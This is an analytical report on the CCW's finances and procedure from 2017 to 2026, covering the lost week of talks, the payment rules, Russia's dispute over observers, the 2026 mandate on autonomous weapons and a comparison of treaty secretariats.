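Brazil, the main debtor, was one of the keenest supporters of the talks by 2018, which also counts against the idea of a pretext. With Austria and Chile, it formally proposed urgent negotiations on a binding treaty to keep meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapons. A government trying to stall the subject would not have made that proposal. Paying for the talks evidently did not mean that a state wanted them to succeed. Australia urged others to pay in full and on time, yet it was one of five states that could not support negotiating a new treaty, along with Russia, Israel, South Korea and the United States.

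The second reading has some merit. The missing sum was trivial for the larger parties, and any of several rich governments could have covered the August session with a donation. That none did suggests the talks were not a high priority for them. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had all supported creating the expert group, but the Campaign thought their aims for it were unambitious. It also wanted the parties to find savings without cancelling key meetings. The parties had chosen to make the talks conditional on the money, and they could presumably have looked harder for a cheaper format when it did not arrive.

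However, a government could refuse to rescue the session for a good reason. If the states that pay also cover the debts of those that don't, the debtors have less incentive to settle. Australia's questions about the reserve reflected this worry. Governments' inaction in May 2017 is therefore weak evidence of their motives, since an unhelpful government and a principled one would have behaved the same way.

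The argument over 2019 makes the idea of a pretext even less plausible. Under the consensus practice, a state that wants fewer meeting days can simply refuse to agree to more. Russia did so openly, in front of 87 other delegations, and did not need unpaid bills as an excuse. At most, the second reading can explain why the parties were so slow to repair the funding system after it had already led to the loss of a week of talks. Lack of money therefore best explains the five days lost in 2017, and disagreement the three lost for 2019.

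The ten days of talks in 2018 give a rough indication of how much the missing week of 2017 mattered. Gill, who was still in the chair, proposed four ways of describing the weapons under discussion, and the parties could not agree on any of them. They broadly accepted that humans should keep control over weapons, but did not agree on what type of control or how much. By then, 28 states had called for a prohibition. France and Germany proposed a political declaration without legal force, others preferred to share good practice in reviewing new weapons, and a few states, including Russia and the United States, thought any concrete step was premature.

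The main product of those ten days was a list of ten possible guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use force. The list took two days of hard negotiation, running late into the evening, and the final report was much shorter than the chair's draft. An extra week in August 2017 might have produced the principles some months earlier. It seems unlikely to have produced a treaty, since twice as much time the following year did not bring one closer.

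### Calls to negotiate elsewhere

Campaigners drew a more radical conclusion from both setbacks. After the cancellation in 2017, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the Campaign, argued that if the Convention could not act, "nations must find other ways to maintain the momentum toward a ban". By then, 19 countries had endorsed a ban. She urged governments that wanted to keep humans in control to pass national laws and negotiate a new treaty.

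In November 2018 the complaint was about the veto rather than money, but the suggested remedy was still to move to another forum. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots blamed a decision-making process that let a single state or a small group thwart the majority, and thought concerned states were increasingly likely to look elsewhere. Groups of willing states had already negotiated separate treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions after the Convention failed to do so, and in 2017 other states used the UN General Assembly to produce a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons.

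A separate process would free the willing majority from Russia's veto and could produce much stronger rules, as it did for mines and cluster munitions. But large states that possess a weapon often stay out of the treaty that bans it. The five states opposed to a new treaty on autonomous weapons had ruled out supporting one in any forum, and several were already using weapons with some degree of autonomy. Campaigners still preferred a strong treaty without those states to endless talks with them, though such a treaty would not bind the militaries that worried them most.

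Leaving would not solve the money problem either. The parties to the cluster munitions treaty cut their 2019 conference from three formal days to two. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention lost a day of their annual meeting in December 2018 and held another day informally, without interpreters. Both treaties had their own support units and, like the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, relied heavily on contributions that some members did not pay.

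## New payment rules and a partial recovery, late 2017 to 2025

The parties began to repair the Convention's funding in November 2017, three months after the lost week of talks. After hearing Ambassador Rowland's report at their annual meeting, they adopted eighteen financial measures covering the Convention, its protocols, the expert groups and the support unit. They added to the measures in 2019 and consolidated them at the review conference of December 2021.

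### The eighteen measures of 2017

Most of the measures concern the months before a meeting, when UNOG has to turn an approved budget into cash. The main ones, according to the United Nations, are these:

- The secretariat presents two budgets to the parties at least ten days before each annual meeting. One is for the next year, and the other is a preliminary budget for the year after.
- UNOG sends invoices by 31 December, or within 30 days of the parties approving the budget if that is later. Each invoice shows old debts as well as the new contribution.
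- UNOG's monthly payment reports go on the Convention's website.
- A party whose debt has reached two full years of contributions should seek a solution with UNOG's finance service and inform the chair.
- A meeting's full budget must be in the account 90 days before the planned opening. If it is not, the chair may, with the parties' approval, make the meeting cheaper by cutting days, holding informal sessions or reducing interpretation.

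UNOG can send invoices based on the preliminary budget without waiting for the parties to approve the final version in November. If the final budget is higher, UNOG sends a second invoice. If it is lower, UNOG confirms the original amount in a letter and does not issue a new invoice.

Several smaller measures limit spending. The chair can ask for a cost estimate before the parties make an expensive decision. Spending over budget requires the parties' approval and enough cash in hand. Meetings are to be paperless, apart from a few copies of decision documents and draft final reports.

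The publicity has been more limited than the 2017 text suggests. By 2023 the support unit was keeping the status of contributions on a restricted web page, though UNODA showed the parties a slide of the largest debtors that year. Any embarrassment was therefore mainly in front of other diplomats.

The option of a cheaper meeting was an improvement. If it had existed in May 2017, Rowland could have proposed a shorter August session, or one with less interpretation, before announcing a cancellation. However, the parties must approve any such change, and under their consensus practice a single party could in principle block it.

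The 90-day rule is also awkward for a budget that runs from January to December, because money for any meeting that opens before 1 April is due before the year begins. The parties departed from the rule in the same report that contained it, by setting a payment deadline for the April 2018 talks only 67 days before they opened.

### Late payment still costs nothing

None of the eighteen measures penalises a party that does not pay. A party that owes two years' contributions is only encouraged to talk to UNOG's finance service. The threshold matches Article 19 of the UN Charter, under which a member state that far behind loses its vote in the General Assembly.

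According to the United Nations, the parties also agreed in November 2019 that a party two years behind on its payments would explain why to the annual meeting, and they encouraged it to consider a multi-year payment plan. But they fixed arrears at the amount originally invoiced, which rules out interest. A debt of US$60,000 from 2017 would still be US$60,000 in 2025, and inflation would have reduced its real value.

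Consensus probably explains much of this mildness, because the debtors would have to agree to any penalty. Taking away a debtor's vote would also have little effect in a body that doesn't vote. The nearest equivalent would be to disregard a debtor's objections, but governments that value their veto would presumably refuse to set that precedent.

A penalty would hardly be worthwhile for the smallest debtors, because some owe little more than the US$100 minimum and pursuing them may cost more than it brings in. It would make more sense for a large economy that owes tens of thousands of dollars, since one such government can hold up a meeting.

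### A spending limit and a reserve for salaries

The 2019 meeting also told the UN to stop spending money it was unlikely to receive. As a percentage of the budget, annual spending must stay below the average share of contributions that the parties had paid by the end of each of the previous three years. For example, if they had paid 85, 90 and 95 per cent, the average would be 90 per cent, and the UN would have to keep spending below US$1.26 million on a budget of US$1.4 million.

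This limit prevents new deficits, but it turns unpaid contributions into a permanent cut to the programme. Parties that pay in full get a smaller programme than they approved, and the debtors lose no more than anyone else. The limit was still sensible, because the treaty had recently run out of money for salaries.

The voluntary reserve that the parties had rejected in 2018 returned a year later as the Working Capital Fund. Its terms seem designed to meet the earlier objections:

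- Only parties may contribute, and they do so voluntarily.
- The money can pay only for the contracts of the support unit's staff.
- It can never cover unpaid contributions. It can only bridge the wait for contributions that the UN reasonably expects to receive.
- The UN repays the fund as soon as those contributions arrive.
- The minimum target is one year of the unit's staff costs.

A donor cannot withdraw its money while the fund exists. If the parties abolish the fund, donors can take their money back with interest or tell the UN to use it for something else. Contributing is therefore closer to making an open-ended loan than to paying another state's debts.

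The unit's 2026 staff budget shows how the fund would work. The United Nations' *Estimated Costs Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2025) put it at US$620,900, or about US$51,700 a month, so the first three months would cost about US$155,000. If only US$100,000 in contributions were available for salaries by then, the fund could lend the other US$55,000 and recover it when more governments paid.

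The fund would have helped in 2018, when the staff lost their funding, but not in May 2017, because it cannot pay for interpreters or a room. The parties protected the staff, who cost less than meetings and provide more continuity. That was probably the right priority, since a lost week of talks is easier to replace than an experienced official.

### The contingency and the five-year budget

The Sixth Review Conference brought the payment rules together in one text, annexed to the United Nations' *Final document of the 6th Review Conference* (2022). The most useful addition in that text was a 5 per cent contingency on every cost estimate. The contingency raises the amount billed to the parties so that likely payments will cover planned spending, whereas the 2019 limit cuts spending to match what the parties pay.

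The United Nations' *Estimated Costs 2023 Group of Experts of the High Contracting Parties* (2022) put the cost of a day and a half of expert talks on mines in 2023 at US$31,500, including a 13 per cent UN overhead. Interpretation and meeting services made up US$26,300 of that. The contingency added US$1,600, for a total of US$33,100. A full two days would have cost only US$300 more, all of it for the webcast.

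With a 5 per cent contingency, the UN bills US$105 for every US$100 it plans to spend, so it can cover its costs even if about 4.8 per cent of the bill goes unpaid. The Mine Ban Treaty had a larger margin. The Oslo Review Conference's *Proposed decisions on the predictability and sustainability of the UN assessed contributions* (2019) recommended keeping a contingency of 15 per cent, which would absorb non-payment of about 13 per cent.

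The contingency slightly qualifies the principle that no party pays another's share. Parties that pay on time advance a little extra money, and part of it covers what the others have not paid. In 2018 Australia and Canada had resisted covering other parties' debts, but three years later the parties evidently found a small, fixed amount acceptable.

The conference also set budgets much further ahead. UNODA lists separate papers for the 2022 cost estimates, the 2023 to 2025 budget and the 2026 budget, which together cover the five years up to the next review conference. Annual meetings still adopt the estimates for particular meetings, but the amounts come from the 2021 decision.

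This has made early invoicing possible, so a government that pays late can no longer easily blame a late invoice. In 2016 the parties approved the next year's programme only on 16 December, nearly eleven weeks before the first payment deadline of 1 March. By the end of October 2023, UNOG had sent invoices for 2024. The CCW Implementation Support Unit's *Rapport de l'Unité d'appui à l'application* (2025) shows that work on the 2026 invoices was under way by September 2025.

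The disadvantage is that the parties fixed their prices in December 2021, before they knew how fast costs would rise. The total bill was US$1,362,200 in both 2023 and 2025. If interpreters or staff become more expensive after prices are fixed, the contingency has to cover the increase as well as the unpaid contributions.

### Payments, savings and staff

In 2023 every meeting went ahead and the support unit had its full staff, which UNODA (2023) attributed to the contingency. The annual meeting opened on 15 November, so its funding was due 90 days earlier, on 17 August. The full amount arrived only in October, at least six weeks late, but the meeting still lasted its planned three days.

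UNODA warned that another year of late payment would probably mean cutting one or more of the meetings at the end of 2024, even with the contingency. In the event the 2024 annual meeting also had three days. A comparison of figures from the CCW Implementation Support Unit for August 2023 and August 2025 shows some improvement, though not in everything:

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions billed for the year | US$1,362,200 | US$1,362,200 |
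| Share paid by 31 August | 90.5% | 91.4% |
| Still unpaid for the year | US$128,758 | US$117,469 |
| Unpaid from earlier years | US$173,935 | US$169,049 |
| Working Capital Fund in September | US$227,221 | US$407,504 |
| Staff of the support unit | One P-3 and one P-4, both temporary | One P-3 and one P-4, both fixed-term |

Payment was almost as slow in 2025 as in 2023. About nine-tenths of the money had arrived after eight months, and the rest came slowly. In September and October 2023 the parties paid only about US$44,000 of the US$129,000 still due for that year. UNODA also mentioned early payments that autumn but called them "very small".

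The old debt appears to have shrunk over the longer term. In October 2023, all the parties together owed about US$257,000 for all years, less than a rough estimate of what Brazil alone may have owed in 2017. The largest old debts must have been either settled or dropped from the accounts, but the figures do not show which.

When the UN closed the accounts for 2018 to 2022, it also found that it had collected US$2.1 million too much from some parties, equal to about a year and a half of bills. The pandemic probably explains part of this, because the meetings it disrupted would have cost less than estimated. UNOG credited the money on the parties' invoices for 2023 and 2024.

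UNOG was also late. It had twelve months, until the end of 2019, to close the 2018 account, but the parties did not receive the first credits until their 2023 invoices. The delay gave finance ministries still waiting for a 2018 refund some excuse for not paying their next bill promptly.

The credits also make the payment rates harder to interpret. UNODA encouraged parties to put the credits toward their contributions, so some of the payments counted in 2023 may have been money the UN already held. Those payments would not have improved liquidity, because a credit reduces what a party owes without bringing in new cash.

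The Working Capital Fund grew much more than the payment rate did. In October 2023 it held about 40 per cent of its US$562,800 target, and the only new contribution in the previous year was US$32,000 from Spain. By September 2025 its balance had risen by about US$180,000. UNODA had suggested that parties donate their credits to the fund, and some may have done so.

At 2026 rates, the US$407,504 in the fund would pay the unit's staff for nearly eight months. That would cover most ordinary delays, since governments pay most of their contributions before September. But the fund was still only about two-thirds full when measured against the 2026 staff budget. The Biological Weapons Convention had introduced a similar fund in 2018, which the BioWeapons Prevention Project reported was fully funded by 2022.

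The staff have gained some security, since a fixed-term UN appointment lasts a year or more, while a temporary one runs for less than a year at a time. The move to fixed-term appointments makes it easier to keep people who know the Convention. P-3 and P-4 are middle grades for UN professionals and normally require at least five and seven years of experience, respectively. The unit still has two officials, one fewer than in the 2008 proposal.

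In 2025, these two officials supported two sessions of the expert group and four informal consultations between those sessions, prepared the meetings under the protocols, and helped choose delegates for sponsored travel. They also approached parties in arrears about their unpaid contributions, which fund the officials' salaries.

The recovery has had little visible effect on national reporting. In 2017, 57 parties submitted the annual compliance report, compared with 58 in 2022 and 55 by mid-September 2023. Some of the unit's work to attract new members took place under a European Union programme, outside the parties' budget.

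### Was the money there for November 2025?

The annual meeting of 12 November 2025 shows how far the finances had recovered. The meeting's full budget had to be in the account 90 days earlier, by 14 August. The published figures are for 31 August, so they include any payments made in the 17 days after the deadline.

The calculation depends on whether the US$1,362,200 bill included the contingency. It did, because UNODA described the same total in 2023 as an estimate with 5 per cent built in, and the 2021 conference had set the budgets for 2023 to 2025 together. The steps are:

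1. Without the contingency, the year's planned costs were US$1,362,200 ÷ 1.05, or about US$1,297,300.
2. Receipts by 31 August were US$1,362,200 − US$117,469, or about US$1,244,700.
3. Receipts therefore covered about 96 per cent of the planned costs and fell about US$52,600 short.

Even with the contingency, the parties had not yet paid for the whole year's programme. It is less clear whether they had missed the deadline for this meeting. The rule requires the account to hold one meeting's budget, and in mid-August it should also have held the staff's salaries for September to December. If the UN was willing to count that money, there may well have been enough for the meeting.

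UNODA's remarks in 2023 suggest a stricter method, in which each meeting has its own funds and the last meetings of the year wait longest for theirs. Under that method, the November 2025 meeting probably missed its deadline, as the 2023 meeting had. It still opened on the planned date, and the only reason it lasted one day was that the group that supplied its chair had made that a condition.

The 90-day rule no longer has the effect it had in May 2017, when a missed deadline soon led to a cancellation. Relaxing the rule is reasonable when the shortfall is a few per cent and most of the missing money is likely to arrive. But this leaves the autumn meetings dependent on UNOG's willingness to wait, and a UN short of cash itself could return to the strict reading without amending the rule.

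The problem is worse for meetings held early in the year. At the November 2025 meeting, the parties scheduled expert talks from 2 March 2026. The money for that session was due on 2 December under the 90-day rule, twenty days later and a month before the 2026 budget year began. Five-year budgets and early invoices help, but many governments cannot pay from budgets their parliaments have not yet passed.

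For 2026 the parties also had to pay for a review conference. The United Nations (2025) estimated the cost of the conference's three-day preparatory meeting at US$99,400. The preparatory meeting, the conference and the unit's staff together came to about US$1,019,400, excluding ten days of expert talks and the protocol meetings. Payment for the conference was due by 18 August 2026.

The parties had less chance than usual to discuss any of this in advance. The programme for the 2025 meeting scheduled the presentation on contributions and the financial outlook for 13 November (United Nations, 2025), but the meeting was shortened and did not sit that day. The final report records that the parties adopted the cost estimates for 2026, but it records no debate on who had paid. The next opportunity was the preparatory meeting of September 2026, whose agenda again included a presentation on the Convention's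 finances (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, 2026).

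## Meetings shortened or blocked although most dues were paid, 2024 to 2026

Although the parties were paying most of what they owed by 2024, they held that year's annual meeting informally, cut the 2025 meeting to a single day, and went through the 2026 review conference without agreeing on its agenda.

Much of the trouble came from a dispute over observers, who include the European Union, the International Committee of the Red Cross and non-governmental organisations. Chapter 10 of the rules of procedure covers their participation. At the start of each annual meeting, the parties confirm the rules that the last review conference adopted. This used to be a formality, but it requires consensus, so any party can block it.

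### The informal meeting of November 2024

Yuri Sterk of Bulgaria chaired the annual meeting that opened on 13 November 2024. Russia would confirm the rules only on certain conditions, according to Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*:

- Observers could attend the official sessions and submit working papers.
- Each could speak only once, informally, in a special segment.
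- That segment would come after the parties had finished with every substantive item on the agenda.
- The statements would have to be "nonpoliticized".

Russia argued that Chapter 10 was very vague and that observers had politicised earlier meetings. Its grievance was mainly about the war in Ukraine, which the European Union had often condemned in its speaking time.

Eleven delegations, including Japan, Peru and the United States, rejected the conditions. Austria noted that a party could already raise a point of order if an observer went too far. It also thought the text clearly gave observers an active role, like the one the Red Cross and other organisations had when states created the Convention. Germany asked whether an annual meeting had the power to reinterpret the rules so drastically. Russia spoke six times in this debate, according to the list of speakers in Reaching Critical Will's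 *Statements from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2024).

After several hours of closed consultations, Sterk announced that the parties could not confirm the rules, and the meeting went ahead informally. Like the 2023 meeting, it had lost most of its first day. The conferences under the two protocols earlier that week had also passed without substantive discussion, which France, Italy, Ukraine and the United States regretted.

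Observers could still speak under the informal format, and Human Rights Watch, the Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots (the Campaign's current name) all spoke on autonomous weapons. Forty-six states jointly expressed concern about reports that Russia was breaking the Convention's rules in Ukraine. The parties also adopted a final report, which set the dates for 2025 and urged everyone to pay. Apparently, a meeting can take decisions without confirmed rules if nobody objects.

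Russia had a reasonable point about the wording, and the parties have no obligation to treat observers as equals. But Russia's remedy went much further than the problem required. It also would not have solved the problem, because all 27 members of the European Union are parties and any of them could have read out the Union's statement as its own.

A standing secretariat with a legal adviser could have compiled thirty years of practice on observers and given an opinion on Germany's question. That might have narrowed the argument, but it probably would not have ended it, because Russia's complaint was political and no secretariat can confirm the rules on the parties' behalf.

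### The vacant chair of 2025

The regional groups take turns supplying the chair. In 2025 it was the turn of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. In September, two months before the meeting, the Movement told the support unit that it could not identify a candidate. The Western and Eastern European groups gave the same answer, according to the United Nations.

On 17 October the Movement nominated Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero, Uganda's deputy permanent representative in Geneva, on the understanding that the meeting would last one day instead of three, hold no general debate, and take only the administrative decisions needed to keep the Convention working in 2026. The parties accepted the chair and the terms by a written silence procedure, under which a proposal passes unless someone objects before a deadline.

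The meeting on 12 November lasted 31 minutes, according to Varella's *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2025). Eighty-five parties took part. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2025 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2025) lists only the chair and the United States as speakers.

The original plan in the United Nations' *Provisional agenda* (2025) included an update from the chair of the expert group and items on finances, the support unit and attracting new members. Delegations submitted 19 working papers in place of speeches. One repeated a statement Brazil had made in September for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons on the basis of the expert group's draft.

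The final report does not explain why three groups had nobody to put forward. Varella found their reluctance unsurprising after some states had used procedural arguments to prevent debate at earlier meetings. Varella is a campaigner, but Uganda's terms support this reading. Without a general debate, the parties did not need to settle when observers could speak, and the final report records no confirmation of the rules.

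A stronger secretariat could probably have helped more here than in 2024. Its head could have looked for candidates earlier and, if the rules allowed, presided until the parties found a chair, which the support unit cannot do. A rule keeping the previous chair in office until a successor takes over would have achieved much the same without new staff.

Even so, a chair willing to serve for three days would have had to ask the parties to confirm the rules. Russia had not changed its position, so the meeting could easily have lost its first day again.

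### How Switzerland came to preside

The same half-hour meeting had to decide who would preside over the review conference of November 2026. It was the turn of the UN's Eastern European group, but the group gave up its right to nominate. Its reasons are unclear. Both Russia and Ukraine are members, which presumably makes it harder to agree on a candidate, though the group had put forward Sterk in 2024.

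The parties passed the task to the Non-Aligned Movement, which again found nobody. The Western European and Others Group was next in the rotation. On 17 June 2026 it nominated Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, and the parties endorsed him a week later by silence procedure.

The conference had gone seven months without a president-designate, and Thöni had less than five months to prepare it. He held his first informal consultations on 8 July and chaired the three-day preparatory meeting in September.

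At that meeting Thöni got the rules confirmed. Russia said it was willing to confirm them for this one technical meeting, on its own understanding that observers would keep to their specialities and accuse no party of anything. If they did not, it would regard the confirmation as void. Thöni took note of the remarks, promised to uphold the rights of delegations, and asked whether anyone objected, and nobody did. Russia had put its conditions on record, but the other parties had not adopted them.

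Russia also gave its fullest account of its reasons. It said that Chapter 10 gave observers no automatic right to speak in official sessions, and that some had used the forum since 2022 to attack parties without offering constructive proposals. It did not oppose observers as such, it added, and thought their expertise could be useful on technical questions. It also complained that European Union countries had rejected a compromise proposed by the chair of the mines protocol's conference.

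### No agenda and no rules in November 2026

The September arrangement did not last. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that on 12 and 13 November the yearly conferences under Protocol V and Amended Protocol II ended without adopting their agendas. Russia now wanted observers confined to a single segment at the end of the day, and an assurance that the whole segment would stop if any party reported a breach of the conditions.

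Ireland, which held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Germany and others objected that one delegation would take over the powers of the conference president. The United Kingdom thought moving observers to the end of the day implied they had nothing to add. The United States, which sided with Russia on much else that month, also objected.

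Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that the Seventh Review Conference opened three days later and Russia blocked its agenda too. The discussions then became informal. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report that describes the conference's final document. The parties also failed to agree on the opening part of their final declaration and could not formally review how the Convention and its protocols were working.

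That review is why the treaty provides for these conferences. The next conference is due in 2031, ten years after the sixth. The final document does not name the states that objected or give their reasons.

Many international bodies would have settled such a dispute by a vote. Here the rules were also in dispute, so a president would have had no agreed basis for calling one. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quoted, argued that consensus had shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible".

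More staff might have helped with the preparation but would probably not have changed Russia's position on observers. The head of a standing secretariat could have consulted Russia and the European Union during the seven months without a president-designate, whereas the support unit's mandate is to assist a chair. But the parties had been arguing about observers since 2023, under several chairs, and Russia told the September meeting that its position had not changed.

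### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The conference still had to decide the future of the expert group, whose three-year mandate was ending. On 4 September the group had adopted a report with agreed elements for an instrument on autonomous weapons. Under these elements, states should keep such weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, duration and area of operation, and be able to switch them off where feasible. The Red Cross objected that the group had only restated general principles without agreeing on any specific prohibition.

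States disagreed about what should follow. The United States wanted a non-binding instrument, which governments could update easily and apply without waiting for ratification. It argued that autonomous functions could reduce danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia also held that existing humanitarian law was enough. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called restrictions or bans premature, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026).

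On the other side, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a new protocol within a year. A more moderate proposal, with a deadline in 2028, had the support of a clear majority early in the week. 日本時事新聞 compared the proposals with the result:

| | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
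| Austria and six others | A new protocol | Annual meeting of 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Majority-backed proposal | A new protocol | Annual meeting of 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided legal status | Annual meeting of 2028 | 10 a year |

The last night of bargaining took place behind closed doors. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reconstructed it from drafts and delegates' accounts. Løvold works for Lex International, a fund that favours a treaty, but the sequence is detailed and fits the final text:

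1. By Thursday evening the main parts of the majority-backed proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording.
2. On Friday afternoon a draft spoke of negotiating a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
3. During the night this became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then the same instrument without the presumption.
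4. At about 2:00 on Saturday the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By 3:30 the verb was "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that the delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. A secretariat's lawyers could have explained what a framework protocol was, or advised against the term, but they could not have supplied those instructions.

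Thöni and the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward", according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Red Cross regretted that the conference did not agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots, which had counted 98 states as supporting or open to negotiating a binding instrument, called the mandate diluted.

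The Swiss claim is partly right. Since 2023 the group's task had been to formulate elements of an instrument, and now it must draft the instrument itself. But its report must also recommend whether the text should become a binding protocol. Because the group works by consensus, the states that refused to negotiate in 2026 can block that recommendation in 2028.

Support outside the Convention was much broader. On 29 October the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the parties to move to negotiations. Russia and the United States were among the five opponents. Grete Herlofson, the secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, had already urged Norway and other countries to prepare a parallel process outside the Convention.

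### Budgets, staff and dates

The conference that could not agree on an agenda had no such difficulty with practical arrangements. These were its main decisions:

- The expert group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, at an estimated cost of US$348,700 for the ten days.
- The support unit will get one additional full-time post because of the growing workload.
- The next annual meeting will take place from 10 to 12 November 2027.

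The estimate is about US$34,900 a day, well below the review conference's roughly US$60,000. At this rate, the week of talks lost in 2017 would cost about US$174,000 today, which is a better guide than the US$300,000 calculated from the review conference's daily cost. The majority-backed proposal for 15 days of talks a year would have added the same US$174,000 to each year's costs.

The new post will give the unit the three officials first proposed in 2008. At the average cost of the two existing posts in the 2026 budget, it would add about US$310,000 a year, or more than a fifth of the present bill, though a junior official would cost less. Parties that had just spent a week blocking one another all agreed to pay for more staff, so they were evidently not divided over the unit's size.

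### The UN's own cash shortage

In 2025 and 2026 the UN itself was short of cash and cutting jobs. The parties pay for the support unit and their own conference services, so the cuts threatened the Convention mainly indirectly, because they could leave UNOG short of interpreters or UNODA's Geneva branch short of officials.

The meetings kept most of their usual services. Three officials from the Geneva branch staffed the half-hour meeting of 2025. One was an associate officer, a grade normally junior to both of the unit's posts, so the branch was probably still lending staff. The UN issued that meeting's main documents in all its official languages but published the final report without formal editing.

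The preparatory meeting of September 2026 ran for three days with interpretation and a live broadcast in six languages. Delegates got a machine-generated transcript that the secretariat did not check. The expert group adopted its report on the last day of its planned session. The review conference opened on schedule and continued well past its fifth day.

It is unclear whether the cuts slowed translation or left posts empty in the Geneva branch, but the lost meeting time has other documented causes: in 2024 and 2026, the dispute over observers, and in 2025, the terms on which Uganda agreed to take the chair.

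The shortage could matter more in 2027. Under the 90-day rule, the money for the March session was due on 1 December 2026, ten days after the review conference approved the dates and cost. The session may therefore depend on whether the UN is willing to wait for the money.

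## What small and large treaty secretariats can do

The third post approved in November 2026 will make the Convention's support unit about as large as its counterparts under other arms treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention, the Mine Ban Convention and the Convention on Cluster Munitions each have a unit of two to four people. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, has its own small secretariat.

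Three much larger bodies check what states do. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) monitors for nuclear explosions, although its treaty has not yet taken effect. The safeguards department of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

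| Institution | Main tasks | Staff | Yearly budget | Source of funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Convention's support unit | Meetings, papers, advice to chairs, collecting reports | 2, with a third approved | US$620,900 (2026) | Assessed contributions |
| Biological Weapons support unit | The same, plus a database of requests for and offers of help | 4 | About US$1.2 million (2026, estimate) | Contributions from the parties |
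| Mine Ban support unit | Meetings, reports, advice inside mined countries | 3.6 | CHF 769,221 (2026) | Voluntary contributions |
| Cluster Munitions support unit | Meetings, reports, technical advice | 2 or 3 (estimate) | CHF 497,138 (2025) | Invoiced and voluntary contributions |
| Arms Trade Treaty secretariat | Conferences, reports, running aid programmes | Fewer than 10 | Over US$1 million, with conferences | Assessed contributions |
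| CTBTO | Worldwide monitoring stations, data analysis | About 300 | About US$130 million | Assessed contributions |
| OPCW | Inspections, laboratory analysis, investigations | About 500 | €80 million to €90 million | Assessed contributions |
| IAEA safeguards | Inspections, cameras and seals, sample analysis | 800 to 900 | Over €150 million | Assessed and voluntary contributions |

The figures for the three large bodies are rounded values for the mid-2020s. The biological weapons budget assumes that its four posts cost the same on average as the Convention's two. The Cluster Munitions unit's salary budget is a little under two-thirds of the Mine Ban unit's, which suggests two or three posts.

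The five small bodies together employ fewer than 25 people, while the safeguards department employs at least thirty times as many. Almost no treaty bodies fall between these sizes. Treaties seem to have either a few staff who help the parties or several hundred who check whether the parties comply.

### Help on request

The Biological Weapons Convention's support unit is the one most like that of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It has worked in the same UNODA branch since 2006, and the treaty's parties pay its full cost, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). In 2022 they increased its staff from three to four. The unit runs an electronic platform on which governments report each year on their laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants.

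The unit's mandate is temporary. Each review conference has renewed it, most recently until 2027, according to UNODA's *Implementation Support Unit*. The next renewal will again need consensus, so in principle a single party could close the unit by refusing to renew the mandate.

The Mine Ban and Cluster Munitions units are based outside the UN, at the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining, which provides their offices and accounting. They also do more work outside meetings. The Mine Ban unit's *Implementation Support Unit 2026 Budget and Work Plan* (2025) allows for up to 26 staff trips.

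Much of that travel concerns deadlines. The Mine Ban Convention gives each party ten years to clear its minefields, and a party that needs longer must ask the others for an extension. The unit advises the government on its request, sometimes in the country itself, and then helps a committee of states analyse it. All the parties then decide together whether to grant the extension. In 2025 the unit advised 14 states on such requests and visited South Sudan, Ethiopia and Burkina Faso, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Implementation Support Unit's *Activities, functioning, and finances of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Implementation Support* (2025).

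A small unit can do little more than advise. It can tell a committee that a clearance plan looks unrealistic, but it has no right to enter a minefield or arsenal uninvited. According to the Convention on Cluster Munitions Implementation Support Unit's *2025 Annual Report*, a party to the convention found stocks in 2025 that it had not known about and asked for advice on destroying them. The unit explained the rules and put the government in touch with experts, whereas an inspectorate would have gone to count the weapons.

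### Paying for the small units

The Mine Ban unit's staff depend entirely on voluntary contributions. Its 2025 work plan cost CHF 775,684, but by the end of September it had received only CHF 384,389 from 15 states, more than half of it from Australia, Canada and Switzerland. The unit had begun cutting costs in July. Its staff spent much of the second half of the year looking for donors, which left less time for mine-affected countries.

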